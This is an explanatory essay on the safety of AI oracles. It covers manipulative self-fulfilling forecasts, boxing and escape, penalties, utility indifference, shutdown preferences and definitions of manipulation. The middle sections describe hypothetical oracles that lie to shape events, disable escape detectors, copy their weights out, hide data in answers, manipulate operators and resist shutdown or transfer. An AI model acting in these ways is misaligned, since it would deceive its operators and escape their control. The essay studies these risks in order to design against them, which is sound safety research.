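Forecasts usually change events by changing somebody's decision, so the operators could ask for a separate forecast for each possible decision. In the Covid-19 example, the oracle could correctly forecast that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the listed decisions.

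However, it gives the oracle a new reason to lie. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm in which a manager chooses between project A, which has a 50% chance of success, and project B, which has a 25% chance. If the oracle reports both honestly, the manager picks A and the oracle's expected loss is 0.25. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance, the manager picks B, which is easier to predict, and the expected loss falls to about 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie because the manager never tries A.

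Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't, in general, stop an oracle from gaining by shaping events. They suggest scoring only the part of the loss that comes from error, leaving out the variance, so that an oracle gains nothing by making events more predictable. For the bank, the loss would then be (*p* − *f*(*p*))², which is zero only at 0.5. Since nobody knows *f*, the operators have to estimate the variance from at least two outcomes for each decision that occurs. That is feasible for traffic forecasts, but much harder for a one-off event like the failure of a particular bank. If there are several fixed points, they also all get the same score.

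Another option they discuss is to reward the oracle according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker. This removes the conflict in the project example, but someone has to write down what the decision-maker wants.

Hudson avoids that by making two or more forecasters compete. Each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the manager towards an easier project, because the others benefit just as much. Suppose both forecasters claim that A has a 20% chance of success, so each scores zero. If one switches to the honest 50%, and the manager acts on the more favourable forecast for each project, the manager picks A. The shared lie isn't stable, because the honest forecaster's expected loss is 0.25 and its rival's is 0.34, so the honest one gains 0.09 by switching.

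He proves that with suitable decision rules the manager chooses the best option, and that no scoring rule without this zero-sum form can do this while treating all outcomes alike. He also tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where he deliberately let training reward the networks for influencing the decision. Without competition, the networks' forecasts across all the actions improved at first and then became less accurate, and the user's results stopped improving. With competition, both kept improving, and manipulation that a network had already learned was removed.

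The proofs assume that the forecasters share the same information, and the list of actions has to be detailed enough that the forecast can't influence choices the list leaves out. In Hudson's example, a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, so the forecast can still influence which dish he orders. The forecasters also have no strict incentive to be accurate about options nobody takes, unless the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random. These conditions are hard to meet for a question like the bank's, where thousands of depositors each make their own decision.

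### Reporting a range

Heitzig argues that the problem is the oracle's freedom to choose among self-consistent answers, not its influence, since people consult oracles in order to be influenced by the answer. He proposes that the oracle follow a rule the designers fix in advance, which is to report the smallest set of probabilities that remains correct even if readers narrow it down and act on only part of it.

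In simple cases the oracle reports an interval between the probability if it gave no answer and the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from there. If the bank has a 10% chance of a run when the oracle gives no answer, and the fixed point is 50%, the oracle would report "between 10% and 50%". This assumes that announcing a range never provokes a stronger reaction than the individual values in it would.

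The oracle no longer has a choice to exploit, but its answer is less precise. The answer also depends heavily on the rule the designers choose. In Heitzig's worked version of the startup example, silence would give a 40% chance of success, and the smallest set contains the pessimistic fixed point but neither of the higher ones. A variant that treats all the fixed points equally gives an interval from 10% to 90%, which is of little use to the founder. The oracle would also need to know how people would react to announcements it never makes. Heitzig leaves open how it could learn this when it can observe outcomes only for the announcements it does make.

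## Why not simply penalise leaving the box, or make the AI indifferent to it?

If an oracle could score higher outside its box, the designers could take points off for leaving, or adjust its rewards so that leaving gains it nothing. Both methods need a definition of leaving that a program can apply.

### What counts as leaving?

An oracle is software, so it can be in several places at once. It might copy its weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, to a rented server while the original keeps running in the box. It might write a different program with the same goals and run it outside. Or it might persuade somebody outside to trade shares or run experiments for it, without any software leaving the box. Designers would want to forbid all of this while still letting the operators move the oracle to a new data centre and run code they have asked it to write.

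Simple rules handle these cases badly:

| Rule | Copies its weights outside | Starts a successor outside | Recruits a person outside | Operators move it | Operators run code they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It must keep running on its original machine | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| No copy of its weights may be outside | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
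| No program it wrote or started may run outside | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Its output may not change anything outside | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |

Only the last rule stops all three kinds of escape, but it also forbids useful answers. Adding "without the operators' permission" would fix that, but the oracle could then get out by persuading the operators to give permission. The rule would have to distinguish freely given permission from permission the oracle obtained by manipulation, and people disagree about what counts as manipulation.

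Even "shut down", which sounds simpler than "leave", is hard to define. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies how to build an AI that cooperates when people try to correct it or switch it off. A program that has barely interacted with the world can shut down by saving itself to disk and cutting the power. But if it has started constructing a building, stopping the heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby, and dismantling the building would mean keeping parts of the program running for days.

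### What a penalty does

Suppose staying in the box is worth 10 points to an oracle and being outside is worth 100. The designers install a detector that catches 95% of escapes, and they deduct 200 points whenever it goes off. Leaving is now worth 100 − 0.95 × 200 = −90, so the oracle stays. But if it can first disable the detector, using time and effort worth 5 points, leaving is worth 95. Raising the penalty to 2,000 makes no difference, because the disabled detector never goes off.

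A larger penalty does help when sabotage might fail. If the oracle has a 90% chance of disabling the detector and will certainly set it off if it fails, leaving is worth 75 points with a penalty of 200 and −105 with a penalty of 2,000. But if an authorised transfer would also set off the detector, the oracle would give up almost 2,000 points to prevent the move, perhaps by misleading the operators about the new site. The operators could turn the detector off for the move, but then the oracle would have a reason to encourage moves.

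The designers could penalise the oracle for leaving the box rather than for triggering the detector. The oracle would then gain nothing by disabling the detector, but the designers would again have to define what counts as leaving.

Designers might also punish failed attempts to leave the box. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that punishing an agent for trying to hijack its own reward would only lead it to deceive and placate its programmers until it was strong enough to succeed. Their argument assumes that the agent plans far ahead and expects a better opportunity later, whereas a simpler system might stop trying.

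Soares and colleagues have a more basic objection. They think it is a mistake to build an agent that looks for ways around a penalty, even if its programmers expect the search to fail. An agent whose goals differ from the ones its programmers intended gains by hiding the difference. If they penalise deception, it has a reason to look for ways of changing their beliefs that their definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare adding such a penalty to putting a cooling element in a toaster that burns bread.

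### The nearest unblocked strategy

Yudkowsky's Arbital entry *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a problem with patching an AI's objective one penalty at a time. If designers add a penalty that rules out the AI's best option, *X*, the next-best option is often *X*′, which is very similar to *X* but falls just outside the penalty's definition.

In Arbital's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage, but as it becomes more capable it plans to give people heroin. The programmers deduct 100 points for that, so it switches to cocaine. They ban all known drugs, and it plans to invent a new one. Later it considers paying people to administer heroin, and then running an advertising campaign to make people want it. Each patch seems to work until the AI can think of more options. Eventually it becomes capable enough to stop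 the programmers from editing its goal, and it carries out its next bad plan.

If the designers penalise sending data over the network, an oracle might hide the data in an answer that somebody will paste into an email. If they limit the length of each answer, it might spread the data over many answers.

This argument applies only when the AI is searching for actions that lead to some result, the setting is too complicated for the designers to check every close substitute, and they can't specify exactly what they want. In noughts and crosses, a designer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square does the same job. In chess, the rules define winning exactly, so a program doesn't need an endless list of bad moves. Even an oracle that can print only "yes" or "no" acts in a far more complicated setting than noughts and crosses, because the effects of each answer depend on the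 people who read it.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky in the comments that adding penalties one by one is doomed, but doubted that reasonable people would try it. He sees the problem as a reason to avoid building AIs that maximise an explicitly written goal. Yudkowsky suspects that the designs Christiano prefers would also end up maximising something over a rich set of options. Arbital suggests giving the AI a list of permitted strategies instead of a growing list of forbidden ones.

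### Penalising large effects

Designers could also penalise any large effect on the world, which would avoid the need to list forbidden actions. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein explored this idea by comparing the world in which an AI is switched on with the world in which it is not. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed penalising actions that change an agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Leaving the box would probably increase that ability a great deal, so the penalty could discourage escape without designers having to define leaving.

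Penalising impact also penalises useful answers, because a useful answer is itself an impact. If an oracle warns about a bank run and the warning prevents it, the world becomes very different from how it would have been if the oracle had stayed silent. A strict penalty would lead the oracle to give answers that nobody acts on.

The result therefore depends on the baseline against which the designers measure the oracle's effect. If the baseline is what would have happened had the oracle stayed silent, the oracle is penalised for being useful. If it is the state of the world before the question, the oracle is also penalised for changes that would have happened anyway, and may have a reason to prevent them. The designers could instead use what would have happened if a human expert had answered. The oracle could then give ordinary advice without a penalty, but it could also be as persuasive as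 the expert might have been.

### Deriving indifference

Indifference removes the benefit of an event instead of punishing the agent for it. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a guard with a detonator who can blow up an AI whose motives nobody fully understands. An AI that planned to turn on people would first try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would have no reason to do so, and the guard could still stop it.

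Armstrong achieves this by changing the AI's utility function *u*, which gives each possible world a score. Let *X* be an event that either happens or doesn't. Among the worlds that share the same history up to that point, let *U*₁ be the average score if *X* happens and *U*₀ the average if it doesn't. The new utility function *v* leaves the worlds without *X* alone and sets

*v* = *u* − *U*₁ + *U*₀

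in the worlds where *X* happens. If *X* is the oracle's release, *U*₁ is 100 and *U*₀ is 10, so the correction subtracts 90. Release is then worth 10, the same as staying. If the chance of release is *p*, the expected utility is 10*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 whatever *p* is.

The designers only need access to the AI's utility function and its estimates. They don't have to understand why release was worth 100, which makes the method attractive for a system too complicated for anyone to understand. They also don't have to decide how large a penalty should be.

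But they can't subtract 90 only once. If the outside world later becomes worth 150, release is worth 60 after the correction and the oracle wants to leave. If it drops to 50, release is worth −40 and the oracle has a reason to resist an authorised transfer. Soares and colleagues prove a similar result for a shutdown button. If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will give up some reward to stop people from pressing the button, and if it is too high, the agent will give up some to get them to press it. In the second case, it might alarm them by deliberately causing harm.

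Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building an AI that wants to be shut down. If it learned to escape human control, it would turn itself off. They recognise that it might manipulate people into shutting it down, but think this is a less serious problem than Soares and colleagues do.

Soares and colleagues keep an agent indifferent by recalculating the correction for every action. Applied to a box, let *N*(*a*) be the agent's expected utility if it takes action *a* and stays inside, and *M*(*a*) its uncorrected expected utility if it takes the same action and gets out. The correction is

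*f*(*a*) = *N*(*a*) − *M*(*a*).

If action *a* leads to release with probability *p*(*a*), its corrected expected utility is

(1 − *p*(*a*))*N*(*a*) + *p*(*a*)[*M*(*a*) + *f*(*a*)] = *N*(*a*).

An indifferent agent ranks its actions only by how well they turn out if it stays in the box, regardless of how likely release is. It therefore behaves as though it were certain to stay, and won't give up anything to get out or to avoid getting out.

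*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates a similar correction with a robot at a concert. The robot gives wristbands to visitors who are old enough to drink, and later earns a point for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. A person checks 1% of visitors, and the robot loses a point for each mistake. The robot expects about 0.50 points per visitor if it gives wristbands only to those who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone, so without the correction it gives them to everyone. The correction cancels what the robot can expect to earn at the bar, so at the door it has no reason to hand out extra wristbands. Once it moves to the bar, it still serves whoever is wearing one.

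Another method ties the reward to what would have happened under a default policy. The robot's reward would depend on whether a visitor would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. Designers could similarly penalise an oracle for leaving unless the operators would have moved it even if it had printed nothing. This would allow an authorised transfer without rewarding persuasion, but someone has to work out what the operators would have done.

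Some simple learning programs are already close to indifferent about interruptions. Arbital's entry *Utility indifference* summarises work on this by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong. A Q-learning agent values each situation by the best action available from it, so it doesn't learn to avoid situations where it gets interrupted. A SARSA agent learns from the actions it took, so it may learn to avoid those situations, although a small change to the algorithm prevents this. But Orseau and Armstrong assume that the agent can't modify its own code.

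### What indifference leaves open

An indifferent agent has no reason either to escape or to stay. Suppose an oracle can answer in two ways. One is worth 10 points and carries no risk of release. The other is worth 10.01 because it uses a slightly faster connection, but it makes release 99% likely. The oracle chooses the second because it counts only what each answer is worth if it stays in the box.

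Small disincentives can also work in the operators' favour. Escaping usually takes effort, and an indifferent oracle would rather spend that effort on its answer. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) analyses simple versions of indifference for a robot that learns a person's goals by interacting with them. In one version, the robot gets the same reward for shutting down that it would have expected after reaching the shutdown button. This doesn't necessarily stop it from taking a route that avoids the button, but in one example, making the detour slightly less rewarding is enough. The safety of such a design can therefore depend on incidental details.

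The correction is also fragile. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting it. They suggest making the correction slightly incomplete, so that the agent keeps a small stake in what it earns after the change. In the oracle's case, cancelling only 99% of the 100 points for release would make getting out worth 10 + 1 = 11 points, while staying would still be worth 10, so the oracle would have a small reason to escape. They designed the repair for agents that switch from one task to another, where a small preference for the later task may do little harm.

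Indifference also does not carry over to other agents that the first one creates. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software to run heavy machinery on a construction site. Making the machines stop when someone presses the shutdown button would take a little extra work. The agent skips that work, even if its utility function for shutdown assigns a huge penalty to machines that keep running. The correction exactly offsets the penalty, so only the saved effort affects the agent's choice. A boxed oracle would likewise have no reason to confine the programs it writes.

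Armstrong warned in 2010 that a self-improving AI might undermine its own indifference, although he expected it would usually keep the correction. Arbital credits Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein with the argument that it would not keep it. Telling the agent to preserve its restrictions above all else isn't a good solution either. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

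The correction can even lead an agent to arrange its own release. Suppose an oracle's next question is equally likely to be easy, worth 10 points, or hard, worth nothing. Without intervening, the oracle expects 5 points. But it could set up a program that releases it whenever the question is hard. It would then stay in the box only when the question is easy, so its expected value given that it stays is 10. The correction gives it the same value if it gets out, so it expects 10 points either way. The oracle therefore sets up the program and leaves half the time, although the questions are no easier than before.

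Soares and colleagues make the same point with a coin toss and a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button, and call the problem "managing the news". They suggest that the agent should consider what its actions cause, not what their results would be evidence for. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed such a rule, but according to Arbital, it would probably make the agent misjudge how the button relates to everything else. Getting the agent to preserve restrictions in its successors looks harder, because the compensation that removes its interest in shutdown also removes its interest in whether shutdown works.

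### Preferences only between lives of the same length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley tries to avoid balancing rewards so precisely. He starts with a theorem about an agent that can change the chance that someone presses its shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists the theorem's six assumptions about the agent. Its preferences don't depend on which other options are available, and they are transitive, so if it prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, it prefers *A* to *C*. It favours higher chances of outcomes it prefers, and doesn't care about shifting probability between outcomes it is indifferent between. It plans by first predicting its later choices. It cares about the results of tampering with the button, but not about the tampering itself.

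Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent a button press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what would follow. Soares and colleagues' results on badly chosen shutdown rewards point to the same difficulty. An ordinary agent stays neutral only if it values the two possibilities exactly equally, so any small improvement to one of them ends its neutrality.

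Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences, meaning that it doesn't rank every pair of options. The agent may prefer one trajectory (a possible course of its life, from start to shutdown) to another of the same length, but never to one of a different length. For example, it prefers earning 6 points in a short life to earning 5, and 51 points in a long life to 50. It has no preference between any short life and any long one, even if the long one earns a million points.

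If the agent chose at random whenever it had no preference, it might resist shutdown half the time. Thornley's answer is that a realistic agent is never certain how long it will run. Each action gives some chance of a short life and some chance of a long one, so the agent can compare actions separately for each length:

| Action | Chance of a short life | Points if short | Chance of a long life | Points if long | Expected points |
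|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown | 90% | 5 | 10% | 50 | 9.5 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 4 | 90% | 49 | 44.5 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because resisting gives it 35 more expected points. Thornley's agent accepts shutdown because resisting lowers its score by one point whether its life turns out short or long. To prove this in general, Thornley needs further assumptions, including that resisting uses up resources the agent could have used for its goals. He thinks this assumption is almost always true.

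*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) applies incomplete preferences to the shutdown problem differently. It represents each act as a shutdown instruction paired with everything else the agent might do, and requires that the agent's preferences over either part not depend on the other.

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained small agents to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button made the game longer. They measured neutrality by how evenly an agent spread its choices over different game lengths, and usefulness by how many coins it collected compared with the most it could have collected at each length. The agents came close to the maximum on both measures. This shows that training can make agents both neutral and useful in a simple setting where the length of a life is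 easy to define.

Thorstad's main objection is that Thornley's agent gives up rewards it could have collected. Suppose a game lasts two steps, but an agent can add three more by pressing a button and then collect another coin. An ordinary agent learns to press it, but Thornley's agent presses it only about half the time, and would do the same if the longer game offered a thousand extra coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss.

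He also doubts that agents need such unusual preferences. People are more likely to ask an agent to shut down when something is going wrong, so the request gives the agent information. An agent that cares about human wishes would also care whether it had ignored the request, which violates the theorem's last assumption. Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. Thornley doubts that training can reliably produce an aversion to tampering with the button. Thorstad replies that this matters only for an agent that would otherwise cause a catastrophe after people had urged it to stop. Like his argument about power-seeking, this reply doesn't address an AI that could leave its box without intending any catastrophe.

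### From shutdown to escape

Same-length preferences would remove one motive for leaving the box, which is to avoid being replaced after a few questions. Thornley's oracle has no reason to leave if escaping takes some effort and would gain it only a longer life.

But the length of an agent's life doesn't depend on where it runs. An oracle that could answer hard questions better with outside data can prefer a life outside the box to an equally long one inside it.

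Same-length preferences might also make shutdown a weaker deterrent. Suppose an oracle expects to earn 90 points by answering 100 questions in its box. If it tries to escape, it has a 10% chance of answering them outside for 100 points, and otherwise the operators shut it down immediately with no points. An ordinary oracle stays, because the attempt earns only 10 points on average. But an oracle that ignores how its actions change the chances of a short or long life compares the options separately for each length. In a long life, the attempt earns 100 points and staying earns 90. In a short life, the attempt earns nothing and staying earns, say, 1 point. If the oracle gives short and long lives equal weight, the attempt scores 50 and staying scores 45.5, so it tries to escape. Thornley recognises that an agent's survival can be evidence about its power, and that this can make resisting shutdown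 attractive. He expects such an agent to devote few resources to resisting, but a software escape may not need many.

The designers could try to extend the idea by removing the oracle's preferences between trajectories in which it leaves at different times or never leaves. They would again need to define leaving. The length of a program's life is easier to define because a clock can usually measure it, although even that becomes unclear if a copy keeps running after the original stops. The oracle would also still choose an answer that was slightly better whether it stayed in the box or left, even if that answer made release almost certain.

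## What counts as manipulation, and can it be written into an objective?

Any rule that relies on the operators' freely given permission needs a definition of manipulation. The strictest definition, which would forbid the oracle to change what its readers believe, fails because answers are meant to change beliefs. Suppose an operator thinks a bank has a 50% chance of failing, and the evidence supports 90%. If the designers deduct a point for every percentage point by which the oracle moves her belief, the oracle loses 40 points for telling her the truth and none for printing a blank page.

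In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) make the same point with a program that decides the order in which students do maths exercises. Its whole purpose is to change what the students believe, and many of them would happily agree to that. Designers therefore need a definition of manipulation that covers only objectionable influence.

### What philosophers have proposed

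The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) begins with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans but has run out of good reasons to offer her. He might charm her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. People commonly call all of these tactics manipulation, which they usually distinguish from coercion and rational persuasion. Philosophers disagree about what the tactics have in common.

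The idea that manipulation bypasses reason fits at least the popular image of subliminal advertising, but none of Irving's tactics bypasses Tonya's reasoning completely. An oracle that quotes an economist because it has worked out that the operator admires her doesn't bypass reason either, since the tactic works only if the operator reasons that this economist is usually right.

Another idea is that manipulation is hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. This definition handles misdirection well but has trouble with nagging and guilt trips, which are easy to notice. Radim Belohrad replies that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, though people who nag usually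 make their intention plain too.

Robert Noggle treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are the norms of belief, desire or emotion, for example by making her more afraid than he thinks the danger warrants. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls this account influencer-centred because it depends on what the influencer intends. It is therefore hard to apply to a language model that has learned which wording wins approval but has no opinion about how frightened people ought to be, even though the model might frighten its readers just as much as a human manipulator would.

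Other philosophers define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. This covers nagging and sulking, but not a misleading forecast, which puts no pressure on anyone. There are also hybrid accounts, and some philosophers doubt that any definition will work, so designers have no agreed definition to copy. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls trickery the most influential account but rejects it, while *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) ranks hidden influence first.

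An oracle can't avoid influencing its readers, but it could still be wrong for it to choose its words for the sake of that influence. Most of the technical proposals try to capture this distinction, which also arises in a debate about medical advice. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation described as having a "90% survival rate" than one described as having a "10% fatality rate". A surgeon has to put one of those figures first, and an oracle would too, so some people conclude that deliberately choosing the more persuasive wording can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a crowded subway train, who can't avoid bumping into people but still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

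### Four criteria

Carroll and colleagues organise definitions of manipulation around four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They focus mainly on manipulation that a system learns without its designers wanting it to.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward during training. Designers can look for incentives by examining the reward and training setup, which makes this the easiest criterion to work with. But a system can have an incentive and never act on it, perhaps because it had too little training to discover how. It can also manipulate people without gaining anything from their reaction. For example, a language model may imitate manipulative writing from the internet.

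Requiring intent would separate a system that reliably acts on its incentives from one that influences people by accident. Carroll and colleagues count a behaviour as intended if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. One possible test, which draws on work by Zach Kenton and colleagues, is to change how people react and see whether the system adapts. If operators stop responding to confident wording and the oracle starts flattering them instead, its influence was probably intended. Other tests check whether the system expected its action to be at least as good as the alternatives, but they require access to its goals and its model of the world, which nobody can simply read off a language model. If the definition leaves intent out, though, a system that tries actions at random during training would count as manipulative the first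 time it stumbled on a harmful trick that increased its reward.

To measure covertness, researchers could ask people whether they knew how a system was trying to change them. But people may be wrong about this, and the question may prompt them to say yes. Researchers could instead measure how well people understand the system, but by that standard almost every modern AI system would count as covert, since even its designers don't fully understand it.

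Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness. They class influence that a person knows about as persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she doesn't. An obvious guilt trip fits none of these categories. If Irving guilt-trips Tonya, she may notice and resent it while still having other acceptable options, so he has neither persuaded nor coerced her. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, though one that sometimes backfires.

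Harm is the criterion people care about most, but like a penalty on impact it needs a baseline, and choosing one is as much a political decision as a technical one. Jonathan Richens and colleagues proposed that an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. If the baseline is how she was before, a news service would count as harming her by keeping her informed. If the baseline is how she would have changed without the system, somebody has to decide what "without" means. She might have used a competitor's product or nothing at all, and she might have become more extreme on her own.

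Requiring the oracle to be truthful wouldn't avoid the problem. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, someone who wants you to stay off a plane tells you about recent crashes, all of which really happened.

### Definitions that regulators and testers use

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act combines several of these criteria. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be the objective of the technique or only its effect.

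The word "purposefully" is hard to apply to software. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* proposes to interpret purposeful manipulation through incentives, intent and covertness, so that the term covers systematic patterns but not chance occurrences. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking for intention in the designers, the product, the user, or the foreseeable effects, as in negligence law. It also points out that small harms can add up, as when a person loses years to mindless scrolling.

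The requirement of harm suits a court, which can examine a case afterwards, better than the designer of an oracle, who has to decide in advance whether the oracle should gain anything from an answer. An answer that persuades an operator to open a network port may cause no significant harm that day.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures a model's attempts at manipulation separately from the effects on the people who talk to it. The tests covered public policy, finance and health, with participants in the UK, the US and India. More attempts did not always come with larger effects, so a count of manipulative messages is a poor guide to how much a model influences people, and a model can be persuasive without using manipulative tactics.

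*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) finds that the models that manipulate most in one task don't reliably manipulate most in another. The highest rates also required instructions that explicitly permitted manipulation, which deployed systems don't normally have. The paper's automatic scorers compare what a model says with facts that the researchers fixed beforehand, such as a product's specifications or which patient should be treated first. That is reasonable for a test, but designers can't build the same scorer into an oracle's objective for real questions, because people consult an oracle when they don't know the answer.

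### Tracing an incentive through a diagram

Designers could leave manipulation undefined and ask only whether the oracle can increase its reward by changing its reader's beliefs. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to answer questions like this. Each diagram has a node for the agent's decision, one or more for its reward, and others for relevant variables. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop.

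An instrumental control incentive is an agent's incentive to affect a variable as a means to its own reward. For a diagram with a single decision *D*, Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive on a variable *X* is possible if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the reward *U*:

*D* → … → *X* → … → *U*.

Suppose an operator asks an oracle whether a bank is safe, and rates the answer as soon as she has read it. The diagram is

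answer → operator's beliefs → approval.

A cautious answer would leave her 50% confident that the oracle has served her well, and a bold one would leave her 90% confident. Her rating is ten times her confidence, so the cautious answer earns 5 points and the bold one 9. The oracle gives the bold answer whether or not the evidence supports it, because her rating doesn't depend on what happens to the bank.

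To check that her beliefs are a means to the reward, imagine that the oracle gives the bold answer but she ends up with the beliefs that the cautious one would have produced. The reward drops from 9 to 5. In general, there is an instrumental control incentive on *X* if some decision *d* gives

E[*U*(*X*_d) | *o*] ≠ E[*U* | *o*]

under every optimal policy. Here *o* is what the agent observes before it decides, and *U*(*X*_d) is the reward if *X* took the value that *d* would have given it while the agent's actual decision stayed the same.

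A path shows only that an incentive is possible. If the operator gave every answer 10 points, the path would still be in the diagram, but the oracle would gain nothing by changing her beliefs. The absence of a path rules the incentive out whatever the numbers are, provided the diagram is correct. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing the causal relationships and can't compare the strengths of different incentives.

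In the earlier bank-run example, a path leads from the forecast through the depositors' beliefs and the run to the accuracy score. A tutoring program rewarded for its students' exam marks also has a path to its reward through their knowledge, but the school wants that incentive. So the method detects influence that serves as a means to reward, whether or not the influence is objectionable.

It also suggests a redesign. Everitt and colleagues consider a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click, which gives it an incentive to change users' opinions so that they click more. They propose training a separate model of the user's preferences and rewarding the system for the clicks that this model predicts. Changing the real user's opinions then earns nothing. For the oracle, the diagram would become

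answer → predicted approval,

with the operator's actual beliefs off to one side.

However, the model has to predict what the original user would have clicked on if earlier posts had not changed her opinions. The oracle has a worse version of this problem, because a single answer can both change the operator's mind and win her approval. If the designers train the model on her past ratings, it learns that bold answers get 9 points. The oracle then still gives bold answers, even though no path runs through her beliefs any more.

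The diagram is also hard to draw. Carroll and colleagues note that the boundaries between a person's beliefs, her preferences and the AI system itself aren't clear, and that a system may represent the world in quite different terms. Its plans might then change someone's mind without looking like plans to do so.

### Blocking one path and keeping the others

In the redesign, approval no longer depends on the real operator. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) offers a more selective method. It calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate actions can easily damage it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The agent maximises only those of its effects on the reward that don't pass through the delicate part.

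To calculate this, the designers choose a default action *ā* and work out what value the delicate state *Z* would have if the agent took it. They then score each possible action *a* by

*U*(*a*, *Z*_ā),

which is the reward that *a* would earn if the delicate state were as the default action would have left it.

Suppose the oracle's reward now has two parts. The operator rates each answer as before, and auditors later award up to 10 points for how well the evidence supported the answer. The default is a short standard reply that would leave the operator 40% confident.

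| Answer | Operator's rating | Audit | Ordinary total | Total with her beliefs held at the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 | 8 | 13 | 12 |
| Bold | 9 | 5 | 14 | 9 |

An ordinary oracle gives the bold answer, but one with a path-specific objective gives the cautious answer, because it no longer gets credit for making the reader confident. Without the audit, both answers would score 4 under the path-specific objective, and the oracle would have no reason to prefer either. Blocking the path through the reader therefore helps only if some other path rewards the oracle for a good answer.

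Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the designers treat the person's position as the delicate state and hold it fixed, the short way appears blocked whatever the agent does, so the agent takes the long way. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. An oracle built like this wouldn't try to make its operator gullible, though it might take advantage of an operator who was already gullible.

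They also ran a simulation of content recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them, and the researchers treated these preferences as delicate. Path-specific objectives slowed the change without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it, because accurate recommendations keep showing people topics they already like, which strengthens those tastes. Even random recommendations changed preferences a little.

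Removing an incentive is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already cope with influences from many directions. But they also warn that the content a particular user finds most interesting might happen to radicalise him, and a system designed only to interest him would then do so without aiming to. Similarly, the answers that auditors like best might be the ones that make operators most dependent on the oracle.

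Beyond a single step, designers can't in general determine from experiments alone how much of an effect passed through the delicate state, so they need a simulator or further assumptions. They also have to observe people's beliefs, at least partly, and decide which parts of a person are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues call that a complicated ethical decision.

### Whose values decide?

Holding a person's preferences at a default also means choosing which version of that person the system serves. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this choice in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant tries to maximise her future satisfaction and finds that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her. She ends up eating badly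 and is truly satisfied, though the earlier Alice would have been horrified.

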